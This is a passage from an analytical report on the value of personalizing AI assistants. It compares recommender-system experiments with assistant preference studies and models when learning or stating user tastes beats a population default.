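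Replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16%, since people could still search and continue series they have started. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) quotes a Netflix figure that 75% of what people watch comes from some sort of recommendation. Both figures can be true because people would have watched something on most of those occasions anyway, so the share of viewing that starts with a recommendation greatly overstates how much viewing recommendations add.

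The 12% loss from switching to a popularity list comes from a simulation, and the true loss could be larger or smaller. Users have learned to trust Netflix's suggestions, and the researchers expect that trust to fall if the suggestions got worse, which would increase the loss. But there may be a better default than the most popular titles, and using it would reduce the loss. A list that everyone sees should cover many tastes and include titles people wouldn't find on their own. In a test on a Swiss news site that Jannach and Jugovac describe, random recommendations drew more clicks than the most popular articles.

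### Who sees a title, and what the recommendation adds

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared two probabilities for each title: the chance that a user watches it when Netflix has chosen to recommend it to that user, and the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They split the difference into three parts. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation. The published shares then imply roughly the following:

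- **Selection (51.3%).** Among the users Netflix picks, 16 in 10,000 would watch the title without a recommendation.
- **Exposure (6.8%).** Recommending the title to average users raises the number from 1 to 3.
- **Targeting (41.9%).** Recommending it to the users Netflix picks raises the number from 16 to 30, a gain of 14 instead of 2. The extra 12 are due to targeting.

Selection is not a benefit of the recommendation, because the viewers it accounts for would have watched anyway. Of the 14 viewers the recommendation adds, 12 depend on showing it to the right people. Some of the added viewers would otherwise have watched another title, so these gains can't be added up across the catalogue.

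The estimated size of the targeting effect depends on the model's assumption that a recommendation adds the same number of logits for every user. A bonus of 1.1 logits raises a 0.1% chance of watching to 0.3%, but it raises a 2% chance to almost 6%. Likely viewers therefore gain more percentage points from the same bonus. If fans of crime dramas tend to find new ones without help, their true bonus is smaller than average and the model overstates the targeting effect.

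Moderately popular titles gain the most from targeting. Hits appeal to so many people that targeting adds little, and the researchers suggest that very obscure titles may be too niche to target well. AI responses fit part of this pattern, since personalization has more to offer on tables, which divide Arena voters, than on length.

### Clicks on a list and use of a whole site

Field experiments avoid the assumptions of a choice model, but their results depend heavily on which outcomes they measure. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) reports a two-week experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. It compared two versions of a shelf of ten podcasts. One held podcasts chosen by a model that used each person's music history, and the other held the podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country.

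The personalized shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9%. This may understate the gain over a pure population default, because the control group's list was already partly tailored. The result shows that data from one activity can reveal tastes in another, which is the idea behind Gemini's use of Gmail and Photos. But the whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about getting people to try something new than about serving regular users.

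A large percentage increase can also reflect a small base. On the *Forbes* website, the best of 20 methods raised the click-through rate (the share of displayed recommendations that people clicked) from about 1% with a popularity list to about 1.4%, a 37% increase.

The Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* measured behaviour more broadly in a 34-day test, described in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2026). About 58,000 subscribers each saw one of two versions of its mobile front page. One ranked articles by popularity, recency and past click-through rate. In the other, a prediction of the reader's own interest made up 20% of the ranking score.

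Personalization raised the click-through rate from 52% to 60%, a relative gain of 14.6%, but the number of articles each reader opened rose by only 1.2%. Most of the gain came from readers scrolling less and seeing 12% fewer articles. Since they still opened slightly more, they probably found what they wanted sooner. Saving effort is a real benefit, but the 14.6% figure doesn't measure how much readers valued it.

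Google News got a similar result in 2010. A new method drew 30% more clicks to its recommendations than the old one, but those clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site didn't rise. People did visit the site 14% more often.

A human editor can provide a stronger default than a popularity list. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) tested an algorithm against the editors of a German news site for over 20 weeks. The algorithm could replace the editor's choice from the fourth article down. It raised clicks on that fourth slot by about 4% on average, and by 18.5% for users with 50 visits. The editor's choice drew more clicks from users with little history, and it also did better on days with surprising news.

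### Two shopping experiments with very different results

Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, ran an experiment on nine million people from January 2020 to December 2021. One group saw products ranked according to their own browsing, and the other saw bestsellers first. Korganbekova and Zuber analysed 635,267 people who shopped for dining chairs in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2024). Personalization had no detectable effect on clicks, but it raised the odds of buying by 1.4% and revenue by 2.1%.

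These averages include people whose rankings did not change. Both groups saw the same rankings on their first visit, and Wayfair failed to recognize about a quarter of its visitors. The effect on people who saw a personalized ranking must have been larger.

The effect was far larger at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun and colleagues, describes an experiment with 555,800 customers that removed personal data from the algorithm behind the homepage recommendations. The click-through rate fell by 75%, page views by 34% and the value of sales by 81%, according to a summary from CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. USC Marshall (2023), another business school, also reports the falls in clicks and sales. Neither summary specifies whether the sales include purchases that began elsewhere on the site, such as with a search. If they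 don't, customers may have made some of the missing purchases through other parts of the site.

Alibaba's default was also poor. Without personal data, the number of different products on the homepage fell from four million to about 280,000, and 1,000 products took 90% of the slots. According to Korganbekova and Zuber, the test lasted only seven hours. It therefore shows the effect of suddenly withdrawing personal data, before the company could improve its default or customers could adjust.

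The two experiments also differ in how much visitors had already indicated about what they wanted, and this difference matters more for assistants. A visitor to Wayfair's dining-chair page has already asked for dining chairs, and the bestsellers on that page are all dining chairs. Because visitors to Alibaba's homepage haven't asked for anything, an algorithm without personal data has little basis for choosing between a phone case and a winter coat. Personal data are worth much more when nothing else indicates what the user wants. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap this explains.

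### Better predictions and better choices

From 2006 to 2009, the Netflix Prize offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict users' film ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own system. A predicted rating can be written as

rating = overall average + film's effect + user's effect + match between user and film

The film's effect is how much better or worse than average people rate it, and the user's effect is how generous that person is with stars. A system that uses only these two effects can predict many ratings fairly well. If Ana gives every film one star more than most people do, accounting for this reduces the error in predicting all her ratings. But the adjustment raises her predicted rating for every film by the same amount, so only the match between her tastes and each film can change which one the system should recommend to her.

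Part of any drop in prediction error therefore doesn't affect recommendations, even though it comes from data about individual users. Reward models trained on pairwise choices don't have this problem, because a user's overall generosity cancels out when the model compares two responses.

Netflix never used the winning method. Jannach and Jugovac say it was unclear whether the extra accuracy would be worth the engineering effort. They also quote Netflix researchers who found that tests on past data did not predict the results of live experiments as well as they would have liked.

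### Engagement and benefit

Even if Netflix's popularity list would reduce engagement by 12%, users would not necessarily be 12% worse off. Someone who skips a mediocre film may read or sleep instead and lose very little, while someone else may spend half an hour looking for a film and lose a pleasant evening.

The choice model could convert engagement into utility, but only with further assumptions. In this kind of model, the expected benefit of having the catalogue on a given day, compared with watching nothing, is

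benefit = −ln(1 − engagement)

in logits. For a user who watches on 50% of days, a 12% fall in engagement costs 0.11 logits per day. For a user who watches on 80% of days, it costs 0.39. Zielnicki and colleagues publish only percentage changes, so the benefit can't be calculated from their results.

The formula also treats the recommendation bonus as something users enjoy. The bonus may instead mean that the homepage made users aware of a title, signaled that they would probably like it, or showed it to them when they were about to go to bed. Because these explanations have different implications for users' welfare, the researchers decline to make precise claims about it. They do expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, who can cancel.

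Shopping data come closer to measuring benefit, because customers spend money and can return products. Korganbekova and Zuber report that personalization reduced returns by 10%, but only for products that the algorithm had personalized for the buyer. People in the personalized group returned other products about as often as the control group did. Shoppers chose which kind to buy, so the comparison isn't random. People who bought a personalized product may simply have had a clearer idea of what they wanted, since the algorithm works from their earlier clicks.

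Other evidence from Wayfair is more convincing. Between 30 and 500 days after a first purchase, the personalized group had 2% to 4% higher odds of buying again. They also used filters slightly less often and took about 4% fewer days to decide. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) estimates from an experiment at the same retailer that personalization increased consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, even though the algorithm gave some weight to profit.

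Dollar estimates of personalization's value depend on the model used. Korganbekova and Zuber calculate that consumer welfare would fall from $25 to $18 if Wayfair could use only the last seven days of each person's browsing. Yet turning personalization off entirely changed purchases by only a percent or two. This could be because shoppers buy about as often without personalization but end up with less suitable furniture, or because the model exaggerates how much they dislike searching.

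### How far does the comparison with assistants hold?

Three quarters of Netflix's gain over random recommendations requires knowing the user. This share isn't directly comparable to the 69% that Fradkin and colleagues attribute to users' tastes in the Arena simulation, because their baseline is the best single model. If they had started from a randomly chosen model, a good default would account for more of the gain and users' tastes for less.

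A prompt usually narrows the options even more than a visit to Wayfair's dining-chair page does, so personal data should help an assistant less on most requests than it helps a homepage. Personalization probably helps more with requests such as "What should I cook tonight?", which are closer to a homepage visit.

Other differences add to the value of personalization in assistants. An assistant can write an answer to suit the user, while a recommender can only choose from its catalogue, so knowing a user's tastes won't help if no film suits them. An assistant can also apply a user's preferred style to many answers, while a recommender has to find a new film each time. Netflix's homepage shows dozens of titles at once, so even a popularity list lets users pick according to their own tastes. An assistant normally gives one answer, and a user who dislikes it has to ask for another.

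Recommendations also influence people in a way that answers mostly don't. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they randomly divided 750 suitable films into three groups. Over six months, users watched 3.0% of the films the site recommended, 1.4% of those the researchers only asked them about, and 1.2% of the rest.

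All three groups of films suited the users equally well, so the recommendation itself made the difference. People can't tell how much they will enjoy a film until they watch it, and a recommendation gives them a reason to expect to enjoy it. Someone who receives an answer from an assistant can read it immediately and judge whether its length and style are right. Writing a better answer therefore doesn't reproduce this part of a recommender's effect on behaviour, although suggesting a film or a product does.

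Recommenders also learn from plentiful feedback that takes users almost no effort to give. Every visit to Netflix shows which titles a person passed over and which one they played. An assistant typically shows its user only one answer, so it can't observe a choice between alternatives. Someone who wanted a shorter answer but didn't complain looks the same in the data as someone who was satisfied.

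## How much must an assistant observe before it beats the default?

With little feedback, an assistant can easily misjudge what a user wants, and answers tailored to a wrong guess serve the user worse than the default. How much feedback the assistant needs before tailoring beats the default depends on how much users differ and how noisy the evidence about each one is.

### Combining one user's data with everyone's

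Suppose an assistant is estimating how warm a tone a user likes. Users' tastes have variance T around the population mean. Each observation, such as a rating of an answer, equals the user's true taste plus noise with variance S. After n observations, the assistant can choose among three estimates. The error of each is its average squared distance from the user's true taste.

- The population mean, which the default uses, has an error of T.
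- The average of the user's own observations has an error of S/n.
- A weighted average of the two, with weight w on the user's own data, has an error of w²S/n + (1 − w)²T.

The weighted average does best when w = nT/(nT + S), which brings its error down to

TS / (nT + S)

*Shrinkage* means estimating a person's preference as a weighted average of that person's data and the population mean. The table shows the errors for T = 1 and S = 4.

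| Observations | Weight on the user's own data | Error of the default | Error of the user's own average | Error of the combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 71% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 91% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

An estimate based only on the user's own data is as accurate as the default after four observations and more accurate after that. An estimate that combines the user's data with the default is more accurate than the default from the first observation. If the population mean is 5 on a 10-point scale of warmth and the user's first rating suggests 8, the combined estimate is 5.6.

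The combined estimate is as accurate as the user's own average would be with S/T, or four, more observations, so an assistant that personalizes well keeps using the population's preferences.

These values of T and S are close to those for emoji on Arena, where the variance in taste across users is about 1 (0.99²). When two responses are otherwise equally good and only one has emoji, a single choice between them is about as informative as a measurement with a noise variance of 4. But only 11% of responses have emoji, so only about a fifth of random pairs would include exactly one response with emoji, and four useful choices would take about 20 comparisons. Weaker tastes, such as those for length, take longer to learn. The standard deviation for length is 0.30, so it would take about 44 comparisons for a user's own data to match the default, even if the responses always differed in length by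 one standard deviation.

Shrinkage works only if the provider knows roughly how much users differ. Suppose it assumes T = 1 when the true variance is 0.25. After one observation, it puts 20% of the weight on the user's own data, and its error is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the default. A provider could make this mistake by relying on the Arena estimates, which may count temporary moods as lasting preferences.

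### What 10 or 40 choices achieve

Fradkin and colleagues simulated a provider that learns all of a user's tastes at once. It starts from the estimated distribution of tastes and updates its estimate of the user's tastes after each choice using Bayes' rule, which applies the same kind of shrinkage. In each round, a simulated user sends a new prompt and sees two responses, one from the model that currently looks best for that user and one from another model chosen at random. The user picks one or rejects both.

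After 10 rounds, the provider closed 29% of the gap between the prompt router, which uses average tastes, and the personalized router, which uses each user's exact tastes. After 40 rounds, it closed 58%, and its choices beat Gemini's ordinary responses 60% of the time. The table compares this with less resource-intensive ways to use learned tastes. The last three columns show gains over Gemini's ordinary responses, in logits.

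| What the provider knows about the user | Choosing among ten finished responses: share of gap closed | One model per user, chosen in advance | Model chosen in advance from tastes and prompt | Steering Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 choices | – | – | – | 0.20 |
| 10 choices | 29% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 20 choices | – | – | – | 0.57 |
| 40 choices | 58% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Exact tastes | 100% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.1 |

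The first column of results roughly follows the shrinkage formula, in which the combined estimate removes a share n/(n + S/T) of the default's error. With S/T = 25, that share is 29% after 10 choices and 62% after 40. By this formula, closing 90% of the gap would take about 225 choices. This is a rough guide, because the user's gain isn't always proportional to the reduction in error.

Learning a user's tastes helps much less when the provider must choose a model before seeing the responses. After 10 choices, the win rate is only 51%, whether or not the provider also uses the prompt. After 40, it is still only 53% or 54%. Better knowledge of the user would not help much. With 40 choices and the prompt, the provider falls 0.60 logits short of the personalized router. Fradkin and colleagues attribute 0.47 logits of this gap to not seeing the responses and only 0.12 to not knowing the user's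 exact tastes.

Steering makes better use of the same evidence. With tastes learned from 40 choices, it produces 63% of the gain it would produce if the provider knew those tastes. The provider adds an instruction only when it estimates that a taste differs from the average by more than 0.35 logits. Shrinkage pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, so users get the default where the evidence is weak. After 40 choices, they get an average of two instructions, compared with three when the provider knows their tastes.

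The simulated provider knows exactly how tastes vary across the population, which a real one would have to estimate. Closing 58% of the gap would add about 0.32 logits. In PRISM-X, where real people judged the responses, using about 46 old ratings per person improved on pooled tuning by only 0.11 logits. That study used a different method and a small model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a real provider may learn more slowly.

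### Starting with a new user

*Cold start* is the problem of serving a user about whom the system knows little or nothing. Recommender systems have had this problem since they first appeared. *The item selection problem for user cold-start recommendation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual remedies require either effort from users or outside information about them, and that websites often can't get either.

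One remedy is to use attributes such as age or location, which in effect replaces the population mean with the mean of a smaller group. If the attributes explain 5% of the variance in tastes, the error in the example above falls from 1 to 0.95 before the user has done anything. A single observation would instead reduce it to 0.8. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025) cautions that attributes may miss individual tastes and that privacy rules can make them hard to collect.

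A system can also use data from similar users. Some of the methods reviewed in *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms* (2014) assign a new user to a group and estimate how much that group likes each item. When the system has very few observations of the user, it bases most of the recommendation on the group's tastes.

Another option is to ask new users to rate a few items. Rating a film that everyone loves reveals little about the user, and users can't rate a divisive film they haven't seen. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* describes a selection rule that addresses this by balancing how informative an item is with how popular it is. An assistant can avoid the problem of unfamiliar items by writing two responses that differ in the relevant way, because the user can read both immediately.

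A new product has no data from earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to supply the starting estimate. For a Swiss traveller, for example, the language model estimates how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel. A formula converts the answer into a weight in a choice model, and the system updates the weight as it observes real choices. On seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this method predicted first choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than starting with no information.

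On most of the datasets, a description of the task alone worked almost as well as one that included the traveller's or buyer's details, so the language model was mostly supplying a good population default. It was also so overconfident that Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from users' choices. They estimate that the model's initial guess is as informative as data from roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users, so it matters little to a provider with millions of users.

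### The cost of trying alternatives

A system that always serves what currently looks best may never discover that a user would prefer something else. For example, someone who sees only formal answers has no chance to react to a casual one. The system therefore has to explore, which *Bandits Warm-up Cold Recommender Systems* (2014) calls a "necessary evil", since a test response may be worse than the default.

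In the steering results of Fradkin and colleagues, the ordinary responses of the five models other than Gemini are on average about 0.7 logits worse than Gemini's. Users in the simulation see both responses and can use the better one, so they mainly lose the time spent reading a second answer. But assistants usually show one answer. If a provider replaced Gemini's response with one from these models in 40 conversations, the user would lose about 27 logits in total. With a later gain of 0.32 logits per request, the user would need more than 80 requests to recover that loss. It would probably take longer, because a reaction to one response is less informative than a choice between two.

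Testing a style hurts users much less than testing a weaker model. The average Arena voter values emoji at only 0.10 logits, so adding or removing them makes almost no difference to the average user, though it can make an answer much worse for a user with a strong taste. The test is also informative because people disagree strongly about emoji. A shorter answer is a worse test, since most people prefer the longer one and tastes for length vary less.

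Bandit algorithms further reduce the exploration needed by favouring alternatives that could plausibly be the best for this user and dropping those that look clearly worse. The simulated provider picked its second model at random, so it probably wasted many comparisons.

### Choosing what to ask

A provider can also learn faster by choosing its questions carefully. PReF, the reward factorization method of Shenfeld and colleagues, needed only 15 chosen comparisons to match more than 40 random ones, because it skips questions whose answers it can already predict. It finds the combination of qualities for which its estimate of the user's preferences is most uncertain, then has a language model write one response that scores high on that combination and one that scores low. On simulated users, its win rate was 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the benefit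 came early. Each simulated user had only two traits, so real people would probably take longer.

Correlations between preferences reduce the number of questions further. If liking detail and liking worked examples have a correlation of 0.6, a reliable answer about one explains 36% (0.6²) of the variance in the other. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system based on this idea. CAPE learns which preferences tend to occur together from other users' complete profiles, asks a new user up to five questions, and predicts the rest.

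CAPE's responses reached 80.8% alignment with the preferences of simulated users who asked medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. A system trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.5% and needed 2.5 to 15 times as many interactions. It had to use a score at the end of each conversation to learn both the correlations and how to ask questions. Most of CAPE's advantage came from the correlations. Adapting each question to earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation. The Arena simulation assumed that tastes are independent, so a provider that knew how they correlate might learn faster than that curve suggests.

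Asking can also make the response worse. Bose and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models tried to find out a user's preferences, and 29% of those attempts led to a response that fit the user worse than a generic one.

### What does a profile add to demographics?

A long profile might let an assistant skip some of this learning. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a profile predicts an individual's answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. In the paper's original version, the model matched 69% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. People matched their own answers 81% of the time two weeks later, so the model matched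 their answers 85% as often as they did themselves.

Similarly, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), from researchers at Columbia University, introduced "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people, each based on the person's answers to over 500 survey questions. The twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a model would be with no information about the person.

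Both groups later made that comparison. Park and colleagues reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people whom the Columbia twins simulate to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and had the twins answer the same questions. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others.

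| Information about the person | Park and colleagues: answers matched | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | – | – |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | – | – |
| Over 500 survey answers | – | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% | – | – |

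Always guessing the most common answer would be 59.3% accurate, while people are 79.5% consistent with their own answers. This default is therefore 75% as accurate as the person, which makes the original 85% less impressive. The interview still closes half of the gap, and adding survey answers closes two thirds. Demographics close about 5%. A random fifth of the interview gives 67.1% accuracy, which achieves more than three quarters of the full interview's gain over the default.

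The Columbia result is much weaker. Over 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 compared with demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still low. More data about the new questions would be of limited help, since the correlation for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 other participants' answers to the same question.

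Differences in the questions probably explain part of the contrast. Park and colleagues found that participants had directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and that the interviews gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The questions in the Columbia studies were about new situations, to which the old surveys were less relevant. Park and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated economic games, in which people decide how to divide or invest money. No version of the simulation, even with both the interview and the surveys, was more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

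Peng and colleagues describe the twins as overly "shrunk" toward the base model, because the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a problem for simulating a population, but some shrinkage is correct when predicting individuals. When information about people has a correlation of 0.2 with their answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers. The low correlation is therefore a more important limitation for personalization than the shrinkage.

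More information can also make a simulated person more stereotyped. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which a few profile variables predicted the Columbia twins' answers better than the real people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from people's writing, and many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. Their average error was low because most people are near the average, but the predictions were less reliable for people who weren't.

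These studies test predictions of survey answers and choices, not of which response a user would prefer. They still suggest that a profile helps when its contents are relevant to the request, and that length alone is a poor measure of its value.

### When tastes and tasks change

Old observations lose value if tastes change. In the earlier example with T = 1, if users' tastes a year ago have a correlation of 0.7 with their tastes now, even a perfect record of the old tastes would leave an error of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, about the same as four new observations. That assumes the provider shrinks the old tastes toward the population mean. If it treats them as current, the error is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. When the correlation is below 0.5, this error exceeds 1, and the user would be better off with the default.

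Forgetting old data too quickly also makes estimates less accurate, because fewer observations are left to average out the noise. In the survey by Park and colleagues, about a fifth of people's answers differed after only two weeks, though probably few people had changed their minds about religion or politics. A system that treated every such difference as a change in taste would mostly be following noise.

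Memory systems have trouble tracking changing preferences. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on AI-written conversations of ten simulated users, whose preferences emerge gradually over about 800 events, such as concerts and family lunches. Systems that link related conversations identified preferences more precisely than systems that search old conversations for similar text. They still had trouble keeping a consistent picture of a user as the history grew longer and topics interfered with one another.

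A new task can make old data less useful even if the user hasn't changed. Bose and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. The same arithmetic applies, but the correlation between tastes in the two subjects replaces the correlation over time. A thousand conversations about code may help an assistant very little when the same user asks for a wedding toast.

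## When is stating preferences worth the user's effort?

Users can tell an assistant what they want, so it doesn't have to infer everything from their past behaviour. Asking for a short answer takes a few seconds, but trying to describe one's taste in prose well enough for an assistant to match it could take an hour and still fail. Users have to decide how much effort a better answer is worth, and many will reasonably accept the default.

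### A model of the decision

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, treat this decision as a trade-off. On one side is *fidelity error*, the squared distance between the output a user wanted and the output the user got. On the other is *communication cost*, the time and effort a user spends conveying preferences to the assistant. The model has four steps:

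1. Each user has a preferred output, which is a point on a single scale. The scale might run from a brief abstract to a detailed one, or from left-wing to right-wing news coverage. Preferences follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI knows this curve but doesn't know where on it the user is.
2. The user can send a message, which equals the true preference plus random noise. More effort means less noise. The message stands for everything the user does to steer the output, including follow-up requests and edits.
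3. The AI returns a weighted average of the message and the population mean, with weight w on the mean. This is shrinkage with a single observation, so a noisier message means a larger w. If the user sends nothing, w is 1 and the output is the default, μ.
4. The user picks the amount of effort that minimizes the total loss, or does the task without AI, which gives a perfect result at a fixed cost.

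For a user whose preference is a distance d from the mean, the total loss from using the AI is

loss = [w(1 − w)σ² + w²d²] − (λ/2) ln w

The part in brackets is the average fidelity error, and the rest is the effort of communicating, a term that comes from information theory. After a message, the AI is left with a fraction w of its original uncertainty about the user (measured as a variance). Halving the uncertainty adds 0.35λ to the effort term. Each further halving adds the same amount but removes less error than the one before. λ (lambda) is the weight given to effort. It is low when communicating is easy or the user cares a lot about the result, and high when the user is in a hurry.

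### Who accepts the default?

Suppose tastes have mean 0 and variance 1. Sending nothing gives a loss of d². If a message is worth sending at all, the best one has

w = λ / (1 + √(1 + 4λ(d² − 1)))

With λ = 1, a user one standard deviation from the mean would choose w = 0.5. The fidelity error is then 0.50 and the communication cost 0.35, for a total of 0.85, compared with 1 for the default. This advantage shrinks for users closer to the mean and disappears at d = √0.75, or about 0.87 standard deviations. Users are distributed along a bell curve, so 61% of them are within that distance and accept the default.

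With λ = 0.25, the threshold falls to about 0.61. A user at that distance from the mean loses 0.37 either way, whether through an error of 0.61² from accepting the default or through 0.14 in error plus 0.23 in effort from sending the best message. About 46% of users are closer to the mean than that and accept the default. Reducing the weight on effort by 75% therefore leads only about 15% of all users to start stating their preferences.

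| Distance from the mean | λ = 1: fidelity error | λ = 1: communication cost | λ = 0.25: fidelity error | λ = 0.25: communication cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Users near the mean accept the default, users farther away tell the AI about their preferences, and the most unusual users do the task themselves. How many work alone depends on how much effort it takes. In the example that Castro and colleagues plot, λ is 1 and the effort of working alone is 1.4, so only users at least about four standard deviations from the mean would do it, or one in 20,000. If the effort were 1, about 15% would.

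Users just close enough to the mean to accept the default have the largest fidelity errors. Among users who accept the default, the error grows with the square of their distance from the mean, and nothing corrects it until a message becomes worth sending. With λ = 1, a user at 0.85 has twice the fidelity error of a user at 2, though the user at 2 is still worse off overall because getting a good result takes effort. A provider could easily miss the user at 0.85, who accepts a mediocre fit without complaint.

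If everyone had to accept the default, the average loss would be 1. Letting people send a message reduces it to about 0.51 with λ = 1 and about 0.27 with λ = 0.25. All of that improvement goes to the people who send one.

The people who send messages also have more varied tastes than the whole population, with a variance of about 2.2 compared with 1 when λ = 1. The AI in the model doesn't account for this and shrinks their messages toward the mean as if they came from typical users. This helps explain why, when everyone uses the AI and stating preferences takes enough effort, users do better on average if the AI assumes that tastes vary more than they really do. A provider should therefore give an explicit instruction more weight than the variance of tastes among all users would suggest.

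### Do users know what they want?

The model assumes that users know their own tastes, the AI's default, and how the AI will respond to a message. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) provide some evidence against the first assumption. They asked 20 people from a university to build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Half, chosen at random, first spent seven minutes sketching ideas on paper. Seven of the ten who didn't sketch kept ChatGPT's first layout, typically a single scrolling page, while six of the ten who sketched built sites with several pages.

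If people already knew exactly what they wanted, seven minutes of sketching should have made little difference. The groups were very small, and being told to plan may itself have encouraged more elaborate sites. Still, the result suggests that part of the effort of communicating a preference is working out what it is, and a better interface for stating preferences wouldn't remove that effort.

The model's formula for the effort of stating a preference also fits some preferences better than others. In the model, an exact message takes infinite effort, because a point on a continuous scale takes endless detail to specify. But a user can fully state "no emoji" in two words, and any preference that has a name is similarly easy to state, however rare it is. Personal writing style is harder to describe, and one participant found ChatGPT useful for structure but "not super useful for writing in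 a way that feels like me".

### Why outputs become more alike

When users accept the default or send only a rough message, their outputs move toward the population mean. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, an effect they call homogenization, and that the variance keeps falling as λ rises. In the example where preferences have a variance of 1, output variance is about 0.82 with λ = 0.25 and 0.53 with λ = 1.

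The proof relies on the assumptions above, including that tastes follow a bell curve and that the AI knows this distribution perfectly. It also assumes that the AI always returns its single best guess. Castro and colleagues expect that sampling from the plausible outputs instead would reduce homogenization but not eliminate it. If people can work without the AI, those with the most unusual tastes may do so when stating their preferences takes a lot of effort, which restores some variety.

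Each user saves more in effort than they lose in fidelity, so their choice is sensible even though the group's writing becomes more uniform.

Where the default is set also affects what people produce, often without bothering them much. If everyone accepted a default 0.2 standard deviations from the true mean, the average squared error would rise only from 1 to 1.04, but everyone's output would shift by 0.2 standard deviations. For example, a small political slant might influence millions of documents without showing up in satisfaction scores.

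Homogenization could build on itself if developers trained each new AI on outputs that people made with the previous one. In the model, if everyone uses the AI and no taste lies beyond some maximum distance from the mean, all outputs eventually become identical. If tastes follow a bell curve, which has no such maximum, outputs can't become identical in a finite number of rounds, and whether variety disappears in the long run is an open question. Variety never disappears if people can work without AI.

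Fresh human data also helps keep outputs varied, but mostly when it comes from unusual people. In simulations, adding data from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while data from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05. These simulations are a warning about careless training more than a forecast, because developers can select their data and collect new human judgments.

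Answers become less homogenized when users can state their preferences with less effort, and a standing instruction greatly reduces the effort per answer because one message serves many answers. If an instruction takes as much effort as a message with λ = 1 but improves 100 answers, the effective λ is 0.01 per answer. The threshold then falls to about 0.18, and only 14% of users would accept the default. So if the model were right about users, almost everyone with a noticeable preference would state it once in a standing instruction.

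### Defaults and required choices

Retirement savings show why people may not state their preferences even when doing so would benefit them. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. In November 1997, the company replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call at any time. Anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

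The researchers compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to make a choice, with those hired in the same months of 1998, who did not. Requiring a choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. The 1997 group started at savings rates that the 1998 group took up to 30 months to reach. However, the company also moved from paper to telephone, and the researchers can't separate the effects of the two changes. Savings balances in the upper part of the distribution were nearly the same in both groups, so the requirement mainly affected people who would otherwise have saved late or not at all.

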